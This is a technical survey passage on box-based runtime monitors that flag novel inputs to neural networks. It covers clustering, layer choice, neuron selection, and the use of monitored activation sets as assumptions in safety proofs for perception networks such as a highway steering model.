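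In a deep network, the calculated limits can become very loose. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 3, the possible change calculated by the simplest method triples at every layer, reaching 243 times the original after five layers. The designer can reduce this growth by applying the change to a later layer, but the guarantee then covers inputs with similar values at that layer rather than inputs with similar pixels.

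### When to widen and when to merge

Merging clusters and widening their boxes both reduce false alarms, but they add different regions. In the example with four correct vectors, widening both boxes by 10% increases their combined area by 21%. The widened boxes contain a new vector at (0.225, 0.165), just outside the original lower box, and still exclude the two wrong vectors. Merging the boxes increases the area nineteenfold and includes both wrong vectors again.

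Widening is better when known inputs fall just outside well-separated boxes. Henzinger and colleagues interpret a false alarm near a box's border as a sign that the box is too tight, and one far outside as a sign of too little training data. Widening a box enough to include a distant vector would extend it in every direction, including those in which known inputs never vary.

Merging boxes is better than widening them when the clustering has split a single group and known inputs often fall between the resulting boxes. Merging two equal clusters also roughly halves the bound on the false-alarm rate for any distribution, because the new box has twice as many vectors, whereas the benefit of widening depends on how quickly the tails fall off. To choose between the two, the designer can find the boxes nearest to each falsely rejected input in a held-out set and check whether the input lies near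 one border, between two clusters or far from all of them.

*BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) combines very small clusters with enlargement to monitor networks that locate and classify objects in traffic scenes. It monitors 1,024 neurons and uses k-means to make clusters of a chosen average size, with up to 8,000 boxes for a class. Boxes built from 100 to 300 vectors each would reject nearly all known objects if the neurons were independent. *BAM* therefore enlarges the boxes to include the closest known vectors outside them, until the monitor accepts 95% of known objects. These vectors have to come from data not used to build the boxes, because a box always contains the vectors it was built from.

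At this 5% false-alarm rate, the box monitor for one network trained on KITTI, a driving dataset, missed between 1.6% and 5.2% of objects from three other image collections. VOS, a method that represents each class by a single normal distribution, missed between 7.5% and 19.0%. On BDD100K, a larger driving dataset, the boxes missed 31% to 48% and VOS missed 42% to 54%. Across all networks and datasets, the boxes missed fewer novel objects than VOS in 16 of 18 comparisons.

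Using many boxes added only moderate computing time. With 7,000 boxes for cars, processing an image with 1,000 candidate objects took 94.4 milliseconds instead of 85.4. The results changed little when Wu, He and colleagues varied the average cluster size from 100 to 300 vectors, probably because the enlargement step widened tighter boxes more.

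## Which layer and which neurons to monitor

Clustering and enlargement adjust the boxes around a given list of measurements. The designer also has to choose what to measure, which can be all or some of the neurons in one or more layers.

### What changes with depth

In a network without skip connections, each layer's values depend only on those of the previous layer. If two inputs produce the same activation vector at one layer, they also produce the same vectors at every later layer. Later layers can therefore lose information that separates novel from known inputs, but they can't recover it.

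A box checks each value separately, so it can detect a novel input only if at least one of the input's values is unusual. This can make the earliest layer a poor choice, despite the apparent advantage of monitoring early. The extreme case is a box over the pixels. In MNIST, the pixels near the edges are almost always black, while many central pixels range from black to white within a single class. A pixel box for the digit 8 would probably reject most pictures of clothing, which often have bright pixels near the edges. But it would accept many images of other digits, because they use the same central area.

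Later layers have the opposite weakness. Training gives inputs of the same class similar values there, but it doesn't reward keeping features that don't help tell the known classes apart. A network that only has to distinguish 0 from 1 could do so by detecting a closed loop. A 6 also has a closed loop, so it might produce a value typical of a 0 at the neuron that detects loops, and the monitor would accept it as a 0.

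In convolutional networks, depth also determines how much of the image each value depends on. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that values in early layers depend on small patches, so a box there constrains edges, colours and fine textures. A box at a deep layer constrains larger structures.

The grouping by class develops at different rates in different architectures. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares which images are neighbours at each layer of networks trained on ImageNet. In convolutional networks, the neighbourhoods change smoothly through most layers, and the final grouping appears abruptly near the output. In a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together, the groups form more gradually. Moving a monitor a few layers earlier may therefore matter more in a convolutional network.

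### Measuring intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a layer is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe its activation vectors without losing much information. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with a method called TwoNN. For each vector, the method divides the distance to the second-nearest vector by the distance to the nearest one. If the vectors are locally spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, this ratio μ satisfies

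P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ, for x ≥ 1.

A vector's nearest neighbor is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches to its second-nearest neighbor. Shrinking a d-dimensional ball's radius by a factor of x leaves x⁻ᵈ of its volume, so the ratio μ of the second-nearest distance to the nearest exceeds x with probability x⁻ᵈ. The average of ln μ is then 1/d, and its inverse estimates the dimension. The median of μ is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.04 in eighteen.

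Ansuini and colleagues applied this to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of seven large categories. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked between 100 and 120, at 20% to 40% of the network's depth. For the last hidden layer, they used about 2,000 images from all categories, and the estimates ranged from about 12 to 25, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 neurons. Networks with lower estimates in this layer classified test images more accurately, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar rise and fall for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

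However, the rise in the estimates can't reflect a rise in the true dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that intrinsic dimension never increases from one layer to the next if each layer is Lipschitz, meaning it can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Most standard layers have this property. Such a layer can bend a curve but cannot turn it into a surface. Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise in estimates in three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

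*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) suggests how such a rise can occur. Suppose the vectors lie on a long, thin ribbon. When the number of vectors is limited, each one's nearest neighbours lie along the ribbon's length, so the estimated dimension is close to one. If the next layer stretches the ribbon's width, the estimate rises to two, although the ribbon was already two-dimensional.

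The estimates for the last hidden layer are more credible than the peaks, because the theorem doesn't rule out the fall in the later layers and Ansuini and colleagues report that TwoNN is accurate below about 20 dimensions. The last-layer estimates also depend on training. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes experiments in which the last layer's estimate fell throughout training on correct labels. With noisy labels, it fell at first and then rose as the network overfitted.

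### What a low dimension predicts for a box

The neurons in a late layer depend on few quantities. This would give a box over them few false alarms if the vectors lay in a plane, but the advantage shrinks as the dimension grows. For 5,000 vectors spread evenly through an 18-dimensional ball, about 2,000 could set the box's limits, ignoring a constant factor. A box over 512 neurons has only 1,024 limits, so each limit could still come from a different vector.

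The surfaces are also curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18, but capturing 90% of the variance with flat coordinates took about 200 dimensions. Curvature can entirely remove the benefit of a low dimension. If a single quantity determines all 512 neurons, and each neuron responds most strongly at a different value of it, then the training vector closest to a neuron's peak sets that neuron's upper limit, and a new input that comes closer exceeds it. With 5,000 training vectors and well-spaced peaks, the false-alarm rate from the upper limits alone is about 512/5,001, or 10%, compared with 9.7% for 512 independent ReLU neurons.

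The number of different training vectors that set the limits of each layer's box therefore predicts false alarms better than the intrinsic dimension does.

A low dimension also means that the vectors leave most of the box empty, but we cannot tell from the dimension whether novel inputs land in the empty part.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is an extreme form of grouping by class. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho introduced the term in 2020 for what happens when training continues after a network classifies its training data perfectly. In the last hidden layer, the vectors of each class converge to their mean, and the class means become equally far apart. With ten classes, the means span only nine dimensions, however wide the layer is.

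In the limit, each class's box would shrink to a point. Shrinkage alone does not raise the false-alarm rate, which depends on how new values rank among the recorded ones, not on the interval's width. The rate stays the same if the activations for new inputs collapse as tightly as those for the training inputs.

Activations may collapse less on new inputs than on the recorded ones, which raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose 40 independent, normally distributed neurons have twice the standard deviation on new known inputs that they had on the 5,000 recorded ones. The box's limits then lie about 1.8 standard deviations from the mean of the new values instead of 3.7, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1.6% to more than 90%. If the spread on held-out inputs is much larger than on recorded ones, a designer can add held-out vectors to the box or monitor an earlier layer where the gap is smaller.

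The effect on misses is harder to predict. Narrow boxes catch more novel inputs if these inputs keep their own variation, and with ten classes and 512 neurons, there are 503 directions in which the class means do not differ. But the network may map a novel input to the mean of a known class, where even a tiny box would accept it. Neural collapse describes the training inputs, so we can't use it to predict which of these happens.

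### Experiments with different layers

Henzinger and colleagues tested all seven combinations of the last three hidden layers in MNIST networks trained on between two and nine of the digits. They accepted an input only if its activations fell inside a box at every monitored layer. Monitoring more layers produced more warnings, and most of the additional ones were correct. Combining layers detected more unknown digits than any single layer when the network had been trained on few digits, but the last layer alone was nearly as good when it had been trained on many.

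One explanation is that a network trained on more digits has to preserve more features in its last layer. But part of the difference comes from the charts showing percentages of all test images, only about 10% of which are novel when the network knows nine digits. Detecting another tenth of the novel images would then add one percentage point to the bar, compared with eight points when the network knows two digits.

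Wu and colleagues compared the last four layers individually, plotting the precision of each layer's warnings against the share of novel inputs it detected. The output layer was best when the known images came from MNIST, but the fourth-to-last layer was better in most cases when they came from Fashion-MNIST. They concluded that no general law yet predicts the best layer.

The number of neurons may be part of the reason. The last four layers of this network have 160, 80, 40 and 10 neurons. With 6,000 vectors and one box per class, the bounds on their false-alarm rates are 5.3%, 2.7%, 1.3% and 0.3%. An earlier layer therefore has to detect enough additional novel inputs to make up for its higher bound.

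Yahiaoui and colleagues started with the penultimate layer, the one just before the output, and added up to four convolutional layers. They used ResNet-18 and the violation count. The table gives AUROC values, where 50% is chance level.

| Monitored layers | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
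| With 1 added layer | 92.9% | 90.3% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| With 2 added layers | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| With 3 added layers | 95.2% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| With 4 added layers | 95.5% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 76.2% |

Adding layers clearly improves the detection of far-novel images. For near-novel images, it makes little difference on CIFAR-10 and reduces the AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 3.4 points, several times the standard deviation between training runs. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to low-level features. Digits and textures differ from CIFAR photographs in their edges and colours, but photographs of other objects mostly do not, so for those photographs the extra measurements add noise.

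The scoring method probably makes the loss larger. Each added layer contributes three measurements per channel, and every violation counts equally. If the added layers have 512 channels each, like the last ones in ResNet-18, one layer adds 1,536 intervals to the penultimate layer's 512. With four added layers, the penultimate layer accounts for less than 8% of the intervals. Giving each layer a fixed share of the score might preserve more of the penultimate layer's ability to detect near novelty. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes, because the method also uses features from the monitored layers to cluster the images.

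### Other detectors and transformers

Studies of other detectors also disagree about intermediate layers. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) considers a hypothetical detector that always uses the best hidden layer of a ResNet-18 for the novel data it faces. This detector would benefit from intermediate layers, but the layer with the strongest response varies with the kind of novel data. At some layers, novel images even score as more familiar than known ones. A designer who doesn't know what kind of novel data to expect therefore can't simply pick the layer with the best average performance.

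*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) compares layers across several architectures in a zero-shot setting, where the model classifies images without training on that task. Most models performed best at the final layer. Single intermediate layers gave small and inconsistent improvements at best, so the paper examines combinations of layers instead. The comparison may favour late layers, because the detector converts each layer's features into class probabilities, while a box doesn't need the features to indicate a class.

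For transformers, Yahiaoui and colleagues used only the output of the last encoder block (encoder blocks are the model's repeated processing stages). On two transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, the violation count with class weighting detected near-novel images with AUROCs of 82.3% and 83.0%, compared with 80.1% and 79.0% for the best rival methods. The last block is evidently usable, but these results don't show whether an earlier one would be better or worse.

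The choice of layer also affects how a monitor responds when familiar objects look different, for instance in blurred photographs. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations* recommends early layers for detecting such changes because they respond to low-level features. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that intermediate layers are less sensitive to changes in the data than the penultimate layer, and that classifiers built on them often generalize better. The two findings are compatible because a classifier can rely on the features that stay stable and ignore the rest, whereas a box responds if any monitored neuron changes. This response is desirable if the designer wants warnings about blurred images that the network may still classify correctly.

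### Separate monitors or one long vector

A designer who monitors several layers can build a monitor for each and require all of them to accept an input, as Henzinger and colleagues do. The designer can also join the layers' activation vectors into one long vector and build a single monitor for it. With one box per class, both methods accept the same inputs, because the long vector lies in its box exactly when each layer's part lies within that layer's limits.

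Separate monitors and a joined monitor differ when a class has several boxes. Suppose a class contains two writing styles, and each layer has one box per style. Separate monitors accept an input that matches one style at an early layer and the other at a later layer, but a joined monitor with one box per style rejects it, so the joined monitor is finer. With ten boxes at each of three layers, separate monitors allow 1,000 combinations, while a joined monitor built from the same ten groups of inputs allows only ten.

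This precision can require many more boxes if inputs form different groups at different layers. The joined monitor could need up to 1,000 to preserve every combination. A class of 6,000 vectors would then average six per box, far too few to set reliable limits over 280 neurons. Separate monitors would still have 600 vectors per box.

Joining the layers also makes the groups harder to find. If all neurons vary equally, a layer of 160 neurons contributes 57% of the squared distance between two joined vectors, and a final layer of 40 contributes only 14%. Suppose that splitting the class into two groups reduces the inertia at the final layer by 40%, but the other 240 neurons don't share this grouping. In the joined vector, the same split reduces the inertia by less than 6%, so the stopping rule with τ = 0.07 would leave the class in a single cluster.

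Henzinger and colleagues chose separate monitors for this reason, arguing that the hierarchy of layers makes dependencies between them less important. Clustering was already the slowest step, taking 159 seconds on MNIST, compared with 8 to create the boxes and 2 to check all 10,000 test images. Yahiaoui and colleagues use joined boxes but form the groups from a smaller set of features.

If separate monitors on three layers each reject 1% of known inputs, together they reject between 1% and 3%, depending on how often they reject the same ones. To guarantee at most 1% overall, the designer can calibrate each monitor to a third of a percent, which requires at least 299 held-out inputs. Combining the layers into a single score before calibration requires only 99.

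### Summarizing convolutional channels

A convolutional layer can have too many values for any of these methods. An early layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR images has 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions, or 65,536 values. If a box over all these values were built from 5,000 vectors per class, a known input would violate about 26 of its limits on average. Reducing each channel to its minimum, its maximum and the share of active positions leaves 192 measurements and bounds the false-alarm rate at 7.7%.

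The summaries also make the monitor less sensitive to position, because a channel's maximum barely changes when an object moves a few pixels. For the same reason, the monitor can miss inputs whose parts are familiar but wrongly arranged. A picture of a face with the eyes below the mouth might have ordinary minima, maxima and active shares at early layers. A later layer is more likely to detect the error because its values depend on larger parts of the image.

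Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested each summary separately. The active share gave the best AUROC for far novelty on CIFAR-10, at 95.8%, but only 72.1% for near novelty on CIFAR-100. The default combination, which includes the penultimate features, scored 94.5% and 77.5% on the same two tests. They consider this combination the most robust choice, although the penultimate features alone reached 79.6% for near novelty on CIFAR-100.

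### Selecting neurons by their gradients

A designer can also monitor only some of a layer's neurons. Cheng and colleagues had to do this because binary decision diagrams can't handle wide layers. For each class c, they kept the neurons n_i for which |∂n_c/∂n_i| was large, meaning that a small change in the neuron strongly affects the class's output n_c.

The output is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons, n_c = Σ w_ci v_i + b_c, so the gradient with respect to neuron i in that layer is just the weight w_ci. The designer can read it from the network without running any data. In earlier layers, the gradient depends on which later neurons are on, so it varies from one input to another and the designer has to decide how to combine the values.

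When neurons are selected by weight alone, the tenfold rescaling of a ReLU neuron may remove it from the selection, because its gradient becomes a tenth as large even though the network's function is unchanged. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the neuron's values avoids this problem, because the product measures how much the neuron changes the output.

Cheng and colleagues do not compare the 21 neurons they selected for their stop-sign monitor with a random selection or with the full layer of 84. Henzinger and colleagues tried to build such a pattern monitor for all 84 neurons and ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes.

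With 912 vectors per class, the same selection would reduce the bound on a box's false-alarm rate from 18% to 4.6%. The selection is worthwhile only if the removed neurons cause many false alarms and detect few novel inputs.

Selecting neurons by gradient is worthwhile only if it does better than selecting them at random. Suppose a box over 512 independent neurons encloses 5,000 vectors. Keeping a random quarter of the neurons reduces the box's false-alarm rate from 18.5% to 5%. A novel input that violates ten of the original limits goes undetected by the smaller box about 5% of the time, but one that violates a single limit goes undetected 75% of the time.

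### When irrelevant neurons detect novelty

A serious objection to selecting neurons by relevance is that a neuron that hardly affects the predicted class may be the one that reacts to a novel input. In the example of a scooter that a network labels as a car, a neuron that responds to handlebars might have almost no weight for the class "car". Its activation would not change the prediction, but it would be unusual enough for a car to justify a warning. A monitor that covers only the neurons relevant to cars would miss it.

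Principal component analysis is open to the same objection. It finds the directions in which the recorded vectors vary most, and the designer keeps the first few. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that the method could identify the relevant neurons for each class, but leave this to future work. The designer can also build the box along these directions. This box can be tighter than an ordinary one when neurons rise and fall together.

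In the toy network, the first principal component accounts for 94% of the variance among the four vectors of class A. The recorded values along it, measured from the mean, run from −0.103 to 0.119. The distant input (2, 0.9) has a value of about −0.012, so a monitor that checks only this component accepts it. The second component accounts for just 6% of the variance, with recorded values from −0.020 to 0.032. The same input has a value of 0.665 along this component, about twenty times the upper limit. A monitor that also checks the second component can therefore detect the input, because known inputs hardly vary along it.

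A simple remedy is to also monitor the length of the residual, the part of each vector that the chosen components leave out. This adds only one upper limit, so it barely changes the bound on false alarms. For a class with 1,300 vectors and 200 components, the bound is about 31% with or without the residual. The components should come from separate data for the bound to hold exactly. A novel input that changes many of the discarded directions can then still trigger a warning, although a small change in one direction may barely affect the residual's length.

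ViM, a detector in the comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues, combines such a residual with the network's outputs. The table compares its false-alarm rate with that of a detector that uses only the highest class probability, when each misses 5% of novel images.

| Known data | Novelty | ViM | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 25.1% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 44.8% | 48.2% |
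| CIFAR-100 | Far | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 62.6% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 24.7% | 51.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 71.4% | 65.7% |

ViM does better on far novelty on every dataset, which supports the objection, but worse on near novelty on the two datasets with many classes. Images of similar objects may vary mostly in the same directions as the known images, in which case the residual would contain little information about them. The two detectors also use the network's outputs differently, so the residual may not explain the whole difference.

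### Class-specific subspaces

The strongest evidence for monitoring relevant features comes from Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*. They studied nearest-neighbour detectors, which depend on distances. To show why high dimensions are a problem for these detectors, they consider 50,000 points spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that contains ten of the points on average needs sides of length 0.996, so a point's nearest neighbours are not close to it. Real features have a lower intrinsic dimension, which makes the effect less extreme, but even with 18 dimensions the sides would be 0.62 long.

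Subspace Nearest Neighbor changes how the network learns. For each input and class, it multiplies every penultimate feature by its weight for that class and adds only the s largest products. Different classes can therefore rely on different features. After training, the detector scales all feature vectors to length 1 and measures the distance from a new input's vector to its k-th nearest training vector.

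Ghosal and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the gap in estimated density between known and novel regions. With m features and N training vectors, the estimated gap is at least the true gap minus an error of order

(k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2).

The error grows with m, but the true gap may grow too, because a very small set of features can leave out information that distinguishes novel inputs. The theorem therefore suggests that an intermediate number of features is best. It doesn't explain the size of the improvement, however, because with k = 20 and N = 50,000, reducing m from 342 to 86 lowers the first term only from 0.98 to 0.91. The theorem also applies only to distances, not to boxes.

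In the experiments, networks with 342 penultimate features learned CIFAR-100 using different shares of those features for each class. Using 25% worked best, and detection deteriorated at 5%. The next table compares ways of choosing the 25%, with results averaged over several novel datasets. The miss rate is measured at a threshold that rejects 5% of known images.

| Features used in training | Miss rate | AUROC |
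|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary nearest neighbours) | 47.2% | 85.3% |
| Most relevant 25% | 31.3% | 90.8% |
| Random 25% | 42.2% | 85.0% |
| Least relevant 25% | 64.0% | 80.8% |

Training with the most relevant features reduces the miss rate by 16 points, compared with 5 points for random features. The method also improves detection of near novelty. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the miss rate falls from 58.3% to 50.1%.

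The experiment doesn't test the objection about the scooter, even though the poor result for the least relevant features seems to contradict it. Each row describes a network trained under a different rule, so the features themselves differ, and forcing a network to classify with its least useful features could damage all of them. The better results also don't show that a designer can discard 75% of an existing network's neurons without losing detection, because the detector's distance uses the whole feature vector.

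DICE, another method in the same comparison, is closer to that situation because it removes less important weights after training. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it missed 20.8% of far-novel images, compared with 28.4% for the energy score, a standard score based on all the weights. DICE did worse on near-novel images, missing 58.6% compared with 50.6% for the energy score. On CIFAR-100, removing the weights reduced the network's accuracy from 75.1% to 68.7%.

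A direct test for a box monitor would be to keep the trained network fixed, build two boxes for each class, one over its most relevant neurons and one over an equal number of its least relevant neurons, and compare their miss rates at the same false-alarm rate. The test should include both near and far novelty, since the methods that improved detection of one often worsened detection of the other.

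## When the monitored set is also the assumption of a safety proof

Coarseness affects false alarms and misses, and it can also make a safety proof fail when the designer uses the monitored set as the proof's assumption. The proof must show that the safety property holds everywhere in the set, but a coarse set may contain points where the property fails even though it holds for every recorded vector.

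### The argument, premise by premise

Formal verification proves that a network has some property for every input in a given set, not only for the tested inputs. This is usually infeasible for a network that processes camera images, because the network can have millions of neurons and nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as constraints on pixels.

The designer can avoid part of the problem by splitting the network at the monitored layer. Let h be the layers up to and including that layer and g the layers after it, so that an input x produces the output g(h(x)). Let S be the monitored set. The argument has two premises:

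1. For every vector v in S, the output g(v) is safe. A verification tool proves this once, before deployment.
2. The vector h(x) of the current input lies in S. The monitor checks this at runtime.

The output for x is therefore safe. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because the proof about g assumes something another part of the system has to guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, stresses that verifying a later component is meaningful only under the assumptions the preceding one establishes.

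If the monitor raises no warning, the input's vector lies in S. The proof covers all of S, so its conclusion holds for known inputs and for novel ones that the monitor misses.

However, the guarantee covers only the property the designer proved, so the network's answer can still be wrong. In a second experiment on runway detection, Dario and colleagues added noise to the test images. At the strongest noise level, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the box monitor accepted about 94% of those. A proof over the boxes would have applied to the detections the monitor accepted, but those detections could still have put the runway in the wrong place.

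The proof also gives no guarantee once the monitor warns. The system then needs a fallback, so frequent false alarms can make the proof useless in practice.

### Verifying a steering network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to a network developed by Audi that reads camera images and computes the next waypoint and orientation for a car to follow. They wanted to prove, among other properties, that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends strongly right.

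This property has a condition on the image, so they trained a second, small network, called an input property characterizer, to recognize the condition from the monitored neurons. The verification tool then searches S for a vector that the characterizer classifies as a right bend and for which the later layers output a suggestion to steer far left. If no such vector exists, the property holds for every accepted image whose bend the characterizer classifies correctly.

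The proof therefore needs a third premise, that the characterizer detects every right bend. Cheng, Huang and colleagues first assume that a characterizer with no errors on its training data makes none elsewhere. They then weaken this assumption by defining γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend that the characterizer misses, which leaves a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ. This figure can overstate how many bends the proof covers, because γ is a share of all images. If 5% of images show a strong right bend and the characterizer misses one in fifty of them, γ is only 0.1%, but the proof leaves out 2% of the bends.

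They considered two ways to choose S. The first is to calculate bounds on each neuron that hold for every possible image. This makes a monitor unnecessary, but the set can be too coarse for a proof, and it allows for images that would never occur on a road, such as images without any texture. They therefore chose the second way, which builds S from the neuron values produced by training data from a segment of the German A9 highway in varying weather and lanes.

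The simplest such set is a box, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that boxes were often not enough for meaningful verification. In some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest differences between the values of adjacent neurons in a layer.

These differences add 2(d − 1) limits to the box's 2d. For 40 neurons and 6,000 vectors, they raise the bound on the false-alarm rate from 1.3% to 2.6%. The bound for an octagon, which constrains every pair of neurons, is 53%. But the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so these differences may miss the pair that matters for a proof because its neurons are not adjacent.

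Using sets of this kind, they proved that the network cannot suggest steering far left on a right bend if the monitor accepts the image. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on a right bend. They suspect a limitation of the network itself, but the failed proof doesn't establish that, because the vector that violates the property might be one that no road image produces. They also don't report how often the monitor would have warned on new images from the highway, so we can't tell how often the successful proof would apply there.

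Layers close to the output leave less of the network to verify, but they may no longer contain the information the characterizer needs. At the chosen layer, the characterizer did little better than chance for conditions such as traffic in an adjacent lane.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose the later layers compute a steering value y = 1.2v₁ − v₂, where larger values mean further left, and any value up to 0.5 is safe. The designer has recorded five vectors.

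| v₁ | v₂ | v₁ − v₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |

The property holds for all five recorded vectors by a wide margin. The box around them is [0.1, 0.9] × [0.2, 0.9]. Its lower right corner, (0.9, 0.2), is far from every recorded vector, but it gives y = 1.08 − 0.2 = 0.88, so the property fails on the box.

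The recorded differences v₁ − v₂ all lie between −0.1 and 0.1. If the designer adds these two limits to the box, the proof takes one line:

y = 0.2v₁ + (v₁ − v₂) ≤ 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.28.

Suppose a new familiar input has the vector (0.6, 0.45). It lies in the box, but its coordinates differ by 0.15, so the tighter monitor rejects it. This warning is false because the input is familiar and its steering value, 0.27, is safe.

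The designer can avoid this false alarm by raising the upper limit on the difference to 0.3. The proof still holds, because y is then at most 0.48. The looser monitor accepts (0.6, 0.45). It may also accept more novel inputs, but their steering values will be safe too.

In this example, the designer could check at runtime whether y exceeds 0.5. That check accepts every safe output, so no set that supports the proof can raise fewer false alarms. The same approach works for the highway property, because the car can compute both the steering suggestion and the characterizer's answer. With the proof, however, the designer knows before deployment that an unsafe output can occur only when the vector leaves S, so on known inputs unsafe outputs are no more frequent than false alarms. A single monitored set can also support proofs of many properties.

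Checking outputs is harder when their safety depends on what the rest of the system does with them. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a network's estimates of its position. They analysed the controller and the aircraft's motion without the network, and computed the weakest assumption about the estimates under which the aircraft stays on the taxiway. This assumption permits every safe sequence of estimates.

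At runtime, however, the aircraft's true position is unknown, which is why the aircraft needs the network. A monitor that receives only the network's estimates has to reject a sequence of estimates if it would be unsafe for some possible true position, even if it is safe for the actual one. The monitor is therefore stricter than one that also receives the true position.

### Empty space in a proof and in novelty detection

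A corner of the monitored set that no image ever reaches has no effect on either error rate in novelty detection, but it can make a safety proof fail, because the property has to hold there too.

The problem grows with the number of neurons. Suppose d independent neurons have normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the output is their sum divided by √d, so it also has a standard deviation of 1. After 6,000 recorded vectors, the largest recorded output is about 3.7, and so is each neuron's upper limit. But at the corner of the box where every neuron is at its upper limit, the output is 3.7√d, or about 23 for 40 neurons and 84 for 512. With 40 neurons, the designer cannot prove any limit below 23, although fewer than one known input in 10¹⁵ would produce an output above 8.

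Limits on differences don't help here, because all the neurons have equal values in that corner. An octagon also limits the sum of each pair, but this lowers the largest possible output for 40 neurons only to about 17. A single limit on the sum of all 40 would solve the problem. The useful constraints are therefore those that match the property, and tightening the shape in other directions adds false alarms without helping the proof.

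If a property holds throughout a set, it also holds throughout any subset, so making the set finer can only help a proof, though it also tends to cause more false alarms. A designer who widens the intervals after the proof, for instance to reach a calibrated false-alarm rate, has to prove the property again for the wider set.

A proof also restricts which neurons the designer can leave out. A novelty monitor can omit any neuron, but if a proof assumes no bounds on a neuron that affects the output, the output may be unbounded too. This can also happen when a monitor tolerates violations of any size.

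When a proof fails, the designer can tighten the set or retrain the later layers on vectors from the empty region, as Cheng, Wu and colleagues did for unsupported corners, and then try the proof again.

### Measured trade-offs

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) reports figures for both provability and coverage on MNIST. It describes each digit by a partial activation pattern, which fixes some neurons as on or off and leaves the others free. The pattern fixes a neuron if it has the same state in at least a share δ of the digit's training images. Lowering δ fixes more neurons, which makes the set finer. Below δ = 1, the set can exclude some of the training images.

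The table combines the counts for all ten digits and the 10,000 test images.

| δ | Test images outside their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image matching another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 21.9% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 70.8% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 92.2% | 0 |

For the digit 1, the pattern with δ = 0.99 was tight enough to prove that the network classifies every possible image with that pattern as a 1, but it excluded 176 of the 1,135 test images of 1s (15.5%). The pattern with δ = 1 excluded only 11, but the proof failed. Even when the proof was limited to images with this pattern that differed from one reference image by at most 0.2 in each pixel, the verifier could rule out misclassification as only two of the nine other digits.

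Used as a runtime assumption, the provable pattern would therefore reject about one in six familiar images of the digit 1. But many of these rejections turned out to be unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from patterns with δ = 0.99 and freed one neuron at a time. They reran the verifier after each step and fixed the neuron again if the proof failed. The table gives their results on a network with four layers of 256 neurons, for the three digits they report in most detail.

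| Digit | Fixed neurons, before | Fixed neurons, after | Test images excluded, before | Test images excluded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 28.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 29.9% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 24.8% | 2.6% |

The original patterns included constraints that the proof didn't need. Removing about a third of the constraints eliminated most of the false alarms without reducing what could be proved. This is the strongest evidence that a designer should choose the set to suit the proof, instead of choosing it for novelty detection and hoping that it supports a proof. However, the looser patterns may miss more novel images, which Geng and colleagues did not measure on MNIST.

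The method needs one run of the verifier for each fixed neuron, or about 700 per digit. A faster version that frees random groups of neurons needed about 30 runs and excluded 6% to 7% of the test images. Neither version was feasible for VGG-19, whose fully connected layers have 8,192 neurons, because current verifiers cannot handle a network of that size.

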